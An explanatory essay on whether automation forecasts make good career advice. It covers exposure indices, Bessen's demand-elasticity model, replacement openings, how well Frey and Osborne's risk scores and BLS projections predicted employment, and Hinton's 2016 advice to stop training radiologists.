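# The Track Record of Career Advice Built on Automation Forecasts

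## What must be true for a forecast about machines to become good career advice?

Career advice built on automation forecasts recommends entering or avoiding occupations based on a prediction about machines. In a 2016 remark transcribed in MRIquestions' *Is the Singularity Near*, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, later argued that Hinton's prediction about diagnosis was within his expertise, but that his recommendation depended on many things outside it.

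Warnings that automation will cause mass job loss are about as old as the computer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by occupation ten years ahead for jobseekers and counsellors. By its account, such fears led to congressional hearings and a presidential commission in the 1950s and 1960s, then faded as growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent. They returned in the late 1980s as microcomputers spread, and again after 2010 with advances in machine learning.

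### From the machine to the person

A capability forecast predicts what a machine will be able to do and by when. It supports the advice "do not train for this" only if several conditions hold. The machine must be able to do the work, employers must adopt it, and employment in the occupation must fall as a result. The fall must come soon enough to matter within the working life of the person asking, and that person must have a better alternative. An expert on machines has special knowledge of only the first condition, and can be right about the technology but wrong about the jobs, or right about both and still send somebody into a worse career.

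A confident forecast about machines may support only a weak prediction about jobs. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that machines will be able to do the work, a 50 percent chance that employers adopt them if so, and a 50 percent chance that employment falls if they do. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, before accounting for uncertainty about timing and alternatives. Better knowledge of the technology would do little to raise it, because even if machines were certain to be able to do the work, the chance would be only 0.25.

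This arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction. Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, and employers are more likely to adopt a machine that does the work cheaply and reliably than one that does it passably. Somebody who expects the cheap and reliable machine might put 0.9 at every step, which gives 0.73. Two forecasters who agree that a machine will "do the task" may therefore differ by a factor of three or four in their final probability. Where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, a situation known as deep uncertainty, multiplying them gives no reliable answer, and a person needs some other rule for choosing.

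The 0.2 is also not the chance that the occupation shrinks. Occupations shrink for many reasons, and past rates are a useful check on any estimate of that chance. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 669 US occupations between 1999 and 2018, about 42 percent shrank at least a little, but only about 15 percent, holding 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. An even chance of some decline is therefore close to the usual rate, while an even chance of a steep decline is more than three times the usual rate. A forecaster who says only that employment "will fall" leaves out what the listener most needs to know, which is how far.

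How far ahead a forecast must look depends partly on how long the job takes to train for. A bank teller in the United States typically needs a high school diploma and brief on-the-job training, so a forecast for the next few years is enough. A medical specialist trains for roughly a decade after university and needs a forecast for the decades after that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that job displacement has typically taken longer than technologists expect, and its projections assume the same gradual pace. It acknowledges that its methods are not designed for rapid change, so its projections are least reliable if AI displaces jobs quickly, which is what worries people.

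### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Much confusion comes from mixing up tasks, which machines take over, with occupations, which people train for. A task is one piece of work, such as counting a cash drawer at the end of a shift. An occupation is the bundle of tasks a worker is hired to do.

Forecasts about machines are usually linked to career advice through exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or assist with. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to measure the reach of large language models, defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact that does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* of August 2026 that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages, adoption or worker replacement, and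 that a "low" rating does not make an occupation safe. The theoretical measures behind the categories also assume AI as it stood no later than mid-2023. TechInformed counted 206 detailed occupations in the top category, including customer service representatives. Yet in *Occupations with the largest job declines*, the Bureau expects employment in customer service to fall by only 5.3 percent between 2025 and 2035.

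Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because machines do the work. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Boardinghouse keepers and telegraph operators disappeared because customers stopped wanting their services. That is not displacement in the strict sense, but it was no better for anyone who had trained as a telegraph operator, so a person choosing a career has reason to care about both.

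High exposure often fails to turn into displacement, partly because of how a job's tasks fit together. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that AI carries out more of a job when the steps it could do are next to one another than when they are scattered among steps it cannot do. AI use can therefore differ considerably between two occupations with identical exposure.

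The tasks in a job also depend on each other. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a drummer, who is no good if he is only mostly on the beat. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that when a machine takes one task, the worker can concentrate on the rest, and those tasks become more valuable because the whole product depends on them. Labour income can therefore rise under partial automation. Exposure indices add up tasks one at a time, so Gans and Goldfarb conclude that they will overstate displacement wherever tasks complement each other in this way. Occupations also gain new tasks as they lose old ones. According to the summary in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat this process as a counterweight to displacement.

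### Why automation sometimes adds jobs

Even if employers adopt the machines and each worker produces more, employment doesn't have to fall. Bessen has the simplest model of this, and it is only a few lines long.

Suppose partial automation cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service to a fraction h of what it was. If customers bought the same amount as before, employment would fall to h times its old level. But if competition forces sellers to pass the savings on, the price also falls to h times its old level, and customers buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

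In Bessen's notation, output is labour times productivity, A, and the price is the wage divided by productivity. Labour is then L = D(p)/A, the amount demanded at price p divided by what one worker can produce. Let A rise by a factor of 1/h. With a constant elasticity, purchases grow by the factor h^(−e), and each purchase takes h times as much labour, so employment changes by the factor

h × h^(−e) = h^(1−e).

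Take h = 0.7, a machine that saves 30 percent of the labour:

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Change in purchases | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1.0 | +43% | none |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

The same machine, working equally well and used just as widely, eliminates a sixth of the jobs in one market and adds a fifth in another. Faster progress enlarges the effect without changing its direction. If the machine saved half the labour instead of 30 percent, employment at an elasticity of 1.5 would rise by 41 percent. People who conclude that jobs will disappear because the technology is improving very fast have ignored demand.

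Bessen reports that during the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Leaving imports aside, that means the industry used roughly three times as much labour even as it automated. But by 2011, makers of broadwoven cloth employed about 16,000 production workers, down from over 300,000 in 1958.

Bessen explains this by a change in the elasticity itself. Consumers will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but only a modest one for draperies, so while cloth is expensive, each price cut opens up new uses. Once cloth is cheap and most needs are met, a further cut adds very little to sales. His estimates, which he calls very rough, put the elasticity for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, for steel at 3.49 in 1860 and 0.16 in 1982, and for motor vehicles at 6.77 in 1910 and 0.15 in 2007.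 With h = 0.7, the formula gives a rise in cotton employment of about 50 percent at the 1810 elasticity and a fall of nearly 30 percent at the 1995 one. The model fits the three industries closely, but they are only three, all in manufacturing, and Bessen grants that the markets where AI is introduced won't necessarily follow a similar pattern.

Bank tellers are the best-known modern case. Bessen's data, described in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), show that the number of tellers in the United States held steady and even rose slightly as cash machines spread. One reason was that banks opened more branches, but that source of demand did not last. *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024) counts 90,783 branches at the peak in 2009 and 12 percent fewer by 2020. It associates the closures with bank fragility and mergers as well as technology,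 so tellers illustrate saturated demand less clearly than cotton does.

The model also requires prices to fall in proportion to the labour saved, and they may not. If labour is only half the cost of the service, or the seller keeps half the saving, a 30 percent saving in labour lowers the price by just 15 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 11 percent, whereas the simple formula gave a rise of 20 percent. The elasticity would have to be about 2.2, instead of 1, to keep employment level. In health care and education, where an insurer or a government often influences the price, customers may see little of the saving.

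As h approaches zero with an elasticity above 1, the formula gives ever larger gains in employment, but at full automation, when h is zero, there is no labour left to multiply and every job is gone. A worker's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether machines can do nearly everything or everything. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) offers a way to think about when that point comes. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job has τ core tasks scattered independently among them, machines can do the entire job with probability β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, that probability is 35 percent when machines can do 90 percent of all tasks, and 90 percent when they can do 99 percent.

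The assumption that tasks are automated independently is doubtful, since the tasks within a job tend to be similar and a machine that can do one may well be able to do the next. If so, whole jobs become automatable earlier than the rule implies. Either way, the fact that elevator operator is the only census occupation eliminated by automation is less reassuring than it looks, because we would also expect a long record of partial automation shortly before full automation became common. Writing in 2019, Bessen limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years because markets might saturate and AI might come to replace many more occupations completely.

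### Openings in a shrinking occupation

Somebody choosing a career does not need the occupation to grow. They need it to hire. Replacement openings are the vacancies that arise because workers retire or leave, and they exist even in an occupation that is getting smaller. Wolf and Lockard (2018), in *Occupational separations*, give the identity that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses:

openings = separations + net change in employment.

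Separations are the people who leave the occupation for another one or leave the labour force. In a declining occupation, the net change is negative and cancels some of the vacancies that leavers would otherwise create.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* profile projects that employment of tellers will fall 13 percent, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035. It also projects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace workers who leave. Over the decade that comes to 268,000 openings, about four-fifths of the number of tellers employed in 2025. The Bureau's *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* explains that in most declining occupations, more workers leave than jobs are lost, and only the fastest-declining occupations have no openings for newcomers.

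The teller figures make shrinking occupations in general look too easy to enter, though, because tellers leave at a high rate. The numbers imply that about 9 percent leave each year, and the projected decline removes only about a seventh of the resulting vacancies. An occupation of 1,000 people that also shrank by 13 percent over ten years, but lost only 3 percent of its members a year, would have about 300 departures. Employers would not replace 130 of those workers, leaving room for 170 newcomers. That is over 40 percent fewer than the 300 who could have entered if employment had held steady. Occupations with long training and good pay tend to have low turnover, so a modest decline in them can seriously reduce students' chances of entry while established workers barely notice it.

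Openings are a limited guide because the Bureau projects demand for workers but not how many people will compete for the jobs. The 26,800 openings could therefore mean a shortage of tellers or a surplus. The Bureau also advises against treating the annual figure as a target for any particular year.

### How to judge the advice

Whether a forecast came true is a poor measure of the career advice people drew from it. The labels "false alarm", for a predicted decline that didn't happen, and "missed warning", for a decline that nobody predicted, describe forecasts rather than advice.

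Career advice should be judged by what a careful person could have known when it was given. If an adviser put the chance of a steep decline at one in five and told a student to go ahead because the career was worth that risk, the advice was not bad merely because the decline came. Some of what mattered in Hinton's case could have been known at the time, since Gans and his co-authors, writing a book soon afterwards, looked into what radiologists do and listed several roles that would remain for people. The outcome still matters because the person who took the advice has to live with it, but it doesn't by itself show whether the adviser reasoned well.

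Advice to avoid an occupation is also only good if the person's next-best option is better, and that option varies from person to person. Consider a school-leaver who could be a teller or a cashier and is warned off teller work because the number of tellers will fall by 13 percent. Suppose the forecast is correct. Median pay in 2025 was $43,030 for tellers and $32,880 for cashiers, and the Bureau expects the number of cashiers to fall as well, by 6.5 percent. If the school-leaver works five years as a teller, loses the job and then earns nothing for a year, total earnings over the six years are $215,150. Six unbroken years as a cashier would bring in $197,280. Even in this pessimistic case, following the advice would cost almost $18,000, although the forecast was right. Medians for all workers are only a rough guide to what a beginner earns, but the gap is wide enough to survive some adjustment.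 For someone with a degree who could become a loan officer, at a median of $76,690, the same advice would be sound, though for reasons that have little to do with automation.

A wrong forecast can also lead to harmless career advice. A person told in 2008 that software would soon eliminate call-centre jobs might have become a general office clerk instead of a customer service representative. The forecast was wrong, as US employment in customer service grew by 32 percent over the following decade. But in 2025 the median clerk earned $45,010 and the median customer service representative $44,770. If pay compared similarly in the years between, the mistaken forecast did that person no financial harm.

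Career advice should be judged separately for each cohort, meaning the people who began or finished training in the same year. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.25 million customer service representatives in 2008, 3.02 million in 2019 and 2.67 million in 2025. These counts are only roughly comparable because the Bureau changed its occupational categories. For the 2008 cohort, a warning of decline was wrong, and it contradicted the best public estimate at the time, which projected 18 percent growth. The occupation was still larger in 2025 than when they joined it. People who started in 2019 entered near the peak. The Bureau had projected a 2 percent decline over ten years, but employment fell by roughly 12 percent in the first six.

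## How well have forecasts picked the occupations that would shrink?

The best-known list of threatened occupations is in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which gave 702 US occupations a probability of automation and put 47 percent of jobs at high risk. It had over 4,100 citations by August 2019, and other researchers had used its scores to estimate job losses in Australia, Germany, Japan, South Africa and 40 developing countries, among others (Coelli and Borland, 2019, *Behind the headline number*). Enough time has passed to compare the scores with what happened to employment.

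### How 47 percent of jobs came to be "at high risk"

Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford University, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of what workers in each occupation do. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could perform all of its tasks, given plenty of data, and 0 if not. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about, and labelled 37 of the 70 automatable.

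A statistical model then extended the labels to the other 632 occupations. O*NET rates every occupation on a set of common scales, and Frey and Osborne picked nine that they thought captured what machines find hard. Three concern dexterity and cramped workspaces, two concern creativity, and four concern social skills such as negotiation and caring for others. From the 70 labelled occupations, the model learned how these ratings went together with the labels. It gave each occupation a number f, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those labelled automatable, and converted it into a probability:

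P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

An f of 0 gives a probability, P, of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives 0.88. P is closer to the chance that the Oxford group would have called the occupation automatable if they had looked at it, though Frey and Osborne call it the probability of computerisation.

The researchers tested the model by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the model could reproduce the experts' labels, but it doesn't show whether the experts were right about what machines could do.

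Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. By this measure, 47 percent of US jobs in 2010 were at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The high-risk cut-off is arbitrary, and changing it greatly alters the share of jobs at high risk. Using slightly different employment data, Coelli and Borland found 64 percent of jobs at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9.

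Coelli and Borland mainly object to the labels. The Oxford group marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O*NET's list of their tasks includes interviewing workers and recommending changes to how a business operates. The group also assumed that the data would be available, which ignores the work of collecting it, an important part of many skilled jobs. The results also conflict with Frey and Osborne's argument that robots' clumsiness would hold automation back, since occupations that demand more dexterity tended to receive higher risk estimates.

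Other researchers reached much lower estimates. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016) that occupations labelled high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. Using a survey of what individual workers do, they later put 9 percent of US jobs at risk. A study by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put the figure at 14 percent across its members. Osborne and Frey replied in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that the 9 percent estimate used sex, education and income as predictors, so an accountant's job was rated safer the more the accountant earned. Coelli and Borland also distrust the 9 percent estimate, which they attribute mainly to survey data that sorted all work into only 39 broad groups. All three estimates rest on the same 70 labels, so agreement among them would not have been independent confirmation.

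### Was it a forecast?

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance. Five years later they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had not addressed the pace of automation.

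The 2013 paper is less cautious than that. It calls the probabilities "a rough timeline", with computers likely to replace workers in the high-probability occupations relatively soon. It argues that truck driving and legal writing will soon be automated. It ends with something close to career advice, saying that workers who want to win the race against technology "will have to acquire creative and social skills".

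Many readers took the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses. *Oops*, a 2022 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, describes the study as estimating that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of US jobs over 20 years. Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) read it much the same way in a 2022 study.

Coelli and Borland test only whether occupations with higher Frey and Osborne scores did worse than occupations with lower ones. This is a lower bar than expecting 47 percent of jobs to have vanished, which would be an unfair standard. It is also the right test for career advice, since a student looking at the list wants to know which occupations to prefer.

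### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with changes in US employment in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The relationship was clearer across the full range of scores, with occupations scored 1 growing by 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than occupations scored 0. But the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. Personal care aides were rated high-risk, but their number grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

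A simpler measure from 2003 did better. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane sorted work by whether it is routine, meaning it follows rules a programmer could write down, and by whether it is manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive occupations, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent between 2013 and 2018, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland took these groups into account, Frey and Osborne's scores added no detectable information. The older measure was not a good guide either, explaining only about 8 percent of the variation in growth.

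The two measures overlap in the occupations that Frey and Osborne forecast well. Their scores put 81 percent of routine cognitive employment at high risk, and those occupations did stagnate. But they also put 61 percent of routine manual employment and 49 percent of non-routine manual employment at high risk, and over these five years both kinds of manual work grew about as fast as professional work. The list would have been a reasonably good guide for a school-leaver deciding whether to avoid clerical jobs, but not manual jobs.

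ITIF compared the scores with employment through the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and weaker employment. Insurance underwriters, which it names as the highest-risk occupation, grew by 16.4 percent, while recreational therapists, the lowest-risk, declined by 8.9 percent. ITIF also cites the 16 million jobs the US economy had added since 2013, but total job growth doesn't show whether the scores ranked occupations correctly.

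A correlation is easier to judge as a betting record. Take two occupations at random and bet that the one with the higher score will do worse. If scores and growth both followed bell curves, the bet would win with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the size of the correlation. For ITIF's 0.26, this is 58 percent. Coelli and Borland's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, which wins 55 percent of the time. Frey and Osborne's scores actually bunch up near 0 and 1, so these figures are approximate, but a coin would win 50 percent.

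Evidence from other countries gives somewhat more support to ranking occupations by risk. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) found that, across 21 countries over about a decade, employment grew in both groups, by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. But countries that faced higher automation risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards, as the OECD notes in its policy brief on the study. Workers with little education were increasingly concentrated in high-risk jobs, but their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, largely because there were fewer of them.

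The most recent test is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by an average of 3 percent in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high risk and 6 percent in those rated moderate risk, and rose by 8 percent in those rated low risk.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these averages. The paper covers only 70 occupations, drawn from the 40 that scored highest and the 40 that scored lowest on a separate measure of how well Microsoft's Copilot assistant can help with the work, so it leaves out most of the labour market. The period also includes the pandemic. The averages are unweighted, so dredge operators count as much as customer service representatives, and one unusual occupation can shift a whole group's average. Employment of models, who are in the high-risk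 group, rose by 131 percent. Without them, that group's average would be a fall of about 6 percent, the same as in the moderate group. A few fast-growing occupations raise the low-risk average considerably, such as prosthodontists, who make false teeth and other dental replacements and whose numbers rose by 55 percent, while the median low-risk occupation hardly grew.

Seven of the 36 high-risk occupations and four of the 18 moderate-risk ones lost a quarter or more of their jobs over the five years. None of the 16 low-risk occupations did, although half of them shrank. In this small sample, a low score was a fairly good sign that an occupation would avoid such heavy losses, but a high score did little to narrow down what would happen.

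### From automation to employment

These tests all compare a score with employment, without checking whether employers automated the work. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) examined that question using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Ratings of vulnerability, together with pay and employment, explained about 15 percent of the differences in automation between jobs. Twenty-five ordinary job features from O*NET explained about 55 percent, and the strongest was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Jobs that became more automated had no systematic change in pay or employment.

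Scholl and Hanson conclude that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes. Their data cannot support so strong a conclusion, because average automation hardly changed over the 20 years, and a period without a revolution is a poor guide to what one would do. In *Automation*, a summary of the study, Hanson adds that the experts' standards may have drifted. If so, automation may have increased greatly without showing up in the reports.

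Automation may also appear unrelated to employment because measures of it mix two kinds of technology. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, then followed workers through US administrative records. Technology that saves labour reduced the earnings of exposed workers in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs. Technology that makes labour more productive raised the total wages paid to the affected groups, mainly because employers hired more people. A measure that combines the two could show no effect on employment even if both effects were large.

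### How often do occupations collapse anyway?

Handel points out that an occupation shrinking by 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in 20 years, which is roughly what the 47 percent figure implies if read as job loss. Only about 15 percent of occupations, holding 9 percent of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent per decade.

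The base rate limits how useful a long list of threatened occupations can be. Suppose that 9 percent of jobs are again in occupations heading for a steep decline, and that all of them are among the 47 percent that Frey and Osborne put at high risk. A worker in a high-risk occupation would then have about a 19 percent chance (9/47) of being in one that declines steeply. So even if the list missed nothing, about four in five of the workers warned would have received a false alarm. The list could do better only if steep declines became much more common than they have been, which many people expect from AI.

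Handel tested the forecasts on the occupations that widely cited books and papers on automation had given as examples. He found 27, including truck drivers, cashiers, lawyers, translators and surgeons. Together they grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all US occupations. Earlier computing had mostly not affected ten of the 27, so any damage to them would have to come from robots and AI. Those ten grew by 13.9 percent. The other 17, which older software and the internet had already affected, grew by only 2.7 percent.

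Handel has figures for 26 of the occupations used as examples in the automation literature. Four of them lost a quarter or more of their jobs over the decade: telemarketers, computer programmers, surgeons and journalists. That is 15 percent, the same as the base rate for all occupations, and the four held less than 3 percent of the group's jobs. On this record, the occupations used as examples were no more likely than others to decline steeply. Automation was also not the main reason for most of the declines. Bureau research mostly attributes the fall in telemarketing to do-not-call registries and caller ID, and the expected decline in programming to offshoring, while Handel thinks robots probably had little to do with the fall in surgeons.

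Twenty-six occupations is a small sample, though, and much of the literature was about changes expected by 2030. Handel's data also end before large language models came into general use. They are evidence against claims that robots and AI were already destroying these jobs in the 2010s, but weaker evidence about the 2020s.

### How accurate are the official projections?

Career counsellors in the United States rely mainly on the Bureau's ten-year projections. Handel's study provides a partial check on them by comparing the projections for 2008–18 with what happened. The Bureau expected the named occupations as a group to grow by 7.8 percent, and they grew by 7.5 percent. It was less accurate for the whole economy, where it expected 15.3 million new jobs and there were 10.0 million, but its figure for total employment in 2018 was only about 3 percent too high.

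Single occupations are another matter.

| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 (%) | Projected 2008–18 (%) | Actual 2008–18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisers | +86.9 | +30.1 | +30.4 |
| Cashiers | +8.8 | +3.5 | +2.8 |
| Labourers and material movers | +4.9 | −0.8 | +27.5 |
| Loan officers | +49.0 | +10.1 | −3.5 |
| Ticket agents | −35.9 | +8.1 | −20.5 |
| Journalists | −19.6 | −6.3 | −28.3 |
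| Surgeons | −8.0 | +17.0 | −30.0 |
| Computer programmers | −30.4 | −2.9 | −41.3 |
| Telemarketers | −36.6 | −11.1 | −50.9 |

The first column comes from a different survey and leaves out the self-employed. Changes in how the Bureau classifies occupations may also explain part of some gaps. Across all 26 occupations, the projection missed by an average of about 15 percentage points. The group total came out right because the Bureau was too pessimistic about the ten occupations that earlier computing had not affected and too optimistic about the others, and these errors cancelled.

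But the projections ranked the occupations much better than they predicted the size of the changes. The correlation between projected and actual growth is about 0.6, so by the same rule of thumb as before, the projections would correctly pick which of two occupations grew more about 70 percent of the time. The three occupations with the largest projected declines (telemarketers, journalists and programmers) were all among the four that fell the most. The Bureau's main error was the size of the declines. It expected telemarketing to lose a ninth of its jobs, but telemarketing lost half. A counsellor who read "−3 percent" for programmers as stability would have been badly misled. The Bureau projected declines for only six of the 26 occupations, so even a small projected decline was a reason to worry. The sample is too small and too unusual for a fair comparison with Frey and Osborne's scores,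 but it suggests that the official projections contain more information.

Past job figures already contained much of that information. Five of the 26 occupations had lost more than 15 percent of their jobs between 1999 and 2009. Four of those five lost at least another fifth in 2008–18, and the exception was welders, whose numbers held steady. Of the other 21, only surgeons saw their numbers fall that far. The Bureau tended to expect declines to slow, but most of these did not slow nearly as much as it expected.

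Any method based on past trends misses turning points. Employment of loan officers had grown by 49 percent before it started to fall. Customer service representatives are a more recent case, after two decades of strong growth. Frey and Osborne made this objection to the Bureau's projections in 2013, arguing that the projections reflect normal technological progress and leave out breakthroughs. They had a point about loan officers, whom they labelled automatable.

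BLS's latest *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, after growing by 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Private health care and social assistance account for about 37 percent of the projected new jobs, mainly because the population is ageing and chronic illness is becoming more common. The release describes AI largely as a source of work. Demand for AI systems, research and consulting is expected to help professional, scientific and technical services grow by 8.6 percent. Demand for electricity to run AI is expected to help make utilities the fastest-growing sector, though they will add only 58,800 jobs.

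The Bureau builds AI into its projections case by case, adjusting the projection for an occupation when its staff have enough evidence to say whether AI will raise or lower employment and by how much. A BLS fact sheet lists computing, the arts and media, business administration and law among the areas where it has made changes. BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* names procurement clerks, credit authorizers, legal secretaries and customer service representatives as occupations in which it expects limited demand and falling employment. *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* (Cunningham, 2026) explains that the state has incorporated the Bureau's research on AI into its own projections. An adviser who checks Oregon's forecast against the national one is therefore partly consulting the same source twice.

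Requiring evidence before adjusting projections protects them from hype but can make them slow to reflect real changes. The Daily Herald, using Bureau data, reported that employment of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. That is more than twice the 2 percent decline the Bureau had projected for the whole decade from 2019 to 2029. One year doesn't establish a trend, but actual declines were also several times larger than the Bureau's earlier projections.

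### What a score can tell someone choosing a job

An exposure or automation score describes tasks. A high score is a reason to find out which parts of the job machines can do, and whether employers are using the machines to cut staff or to get more from the staff they have. Work by Kogan and colleagues suggests that these two uses have very different effects. Frey and Osborne's scores should shift a person's expectations about employment only slightly from the base rate.

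A score also depends on the accuracy of the capability forecast behind it. Frey and Osborne rated creative and socially demanding occupations as low-risk because they thought computers were unlikely to manage such work in the next decade or two. They gave writers a score of 0.038 and editors 0.055, among the safest on the list. Their forecast was wrong. Broady and colleagues describe language models that write stories and computer code, and cite a 2025 study in which several models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people.

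Anyone who chose writing in 2013 because computers would be bad at it relied on a mistaken forecast, but that mistake had not yet led to job losses across the occupation by 2024. The number of writers rose by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, while the number of editors fell by 1 percent. Those figures end only two years after ChatGPT appeared, which is too soon to tell someone starting out now that writing is safe.

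## Was it a mistake to tell doctors to avoid radiology?

In 2016, Hinton predicted that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five or ten years and recommended that people stop training them. He also said there were "plenty of radiologists already", as a radiology resident recalled in The New Republic in 2024. People quote this claim less often, but the recommendation relies on it, because a country with plenty of specialists loses little by pausing their training.

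The recommendation was a mistake. The ten years are now up, and the forecast has come true for some kinds of scan but not for radiology as a whole.

### How well AI reads scans

The best evidence comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening. False positives did not rise significantly, and radiologists had 44.2 percent less reading to do.

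Finding more cancers does not always help patients, since some cancers would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Another check is how many cancers doctors diagnose between screenings. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported 12 percent fewer of these cancers with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without.

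Radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, so the trial doesn't show that AI beats radiologists. The labour saving came from dropping the second reader. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist. If the rest went to two, that makes 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a saving of 45 percent, which is almost exactly what the trial found. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so this saving isn't available there.

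AI working alone is a more direct test of Hinton's forecast. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial covered by the 2026 review, AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists (95 percent confidence interval, 93 to 104 percent). *ESR Essentials*, which sets out recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, is a little less favourable to AI. It reports that one AI system outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists on collections of test cases, but that AI did about as well as people on mammograms from ordinary screening programmes. Hinton's forecast therefore proved roughly right for mammograms within his ten years.

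Mammography is a narrow case, though, with one kind of image and one disease to look for. Mousa explained in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that most radiology models detect a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of US scans.

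Broader systems are coming. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a tool from the company Aidoc that drafts reports on chest X-rays. The designation, from the US medical regulator, speeds up review but is not an approval. But *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* cites Stanford researchers who found that AI imaging tools can make up diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed.

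Hinton's forecast arguably came true almost at once if beating radiologists at a single task is enough. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By a stricter standard, the forecast had not come true by late 2026, because no machine in general use could report better than a radiologist on whatever scans arrive in a day.

### What Hinton says he got wrong

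*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) quotes from an email exchange with Hinton, who thought he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This supports his forecast more than his recommendation, because a machine that analyses images is a reason to stop training radiologists only if analysing images is nearly all they do.

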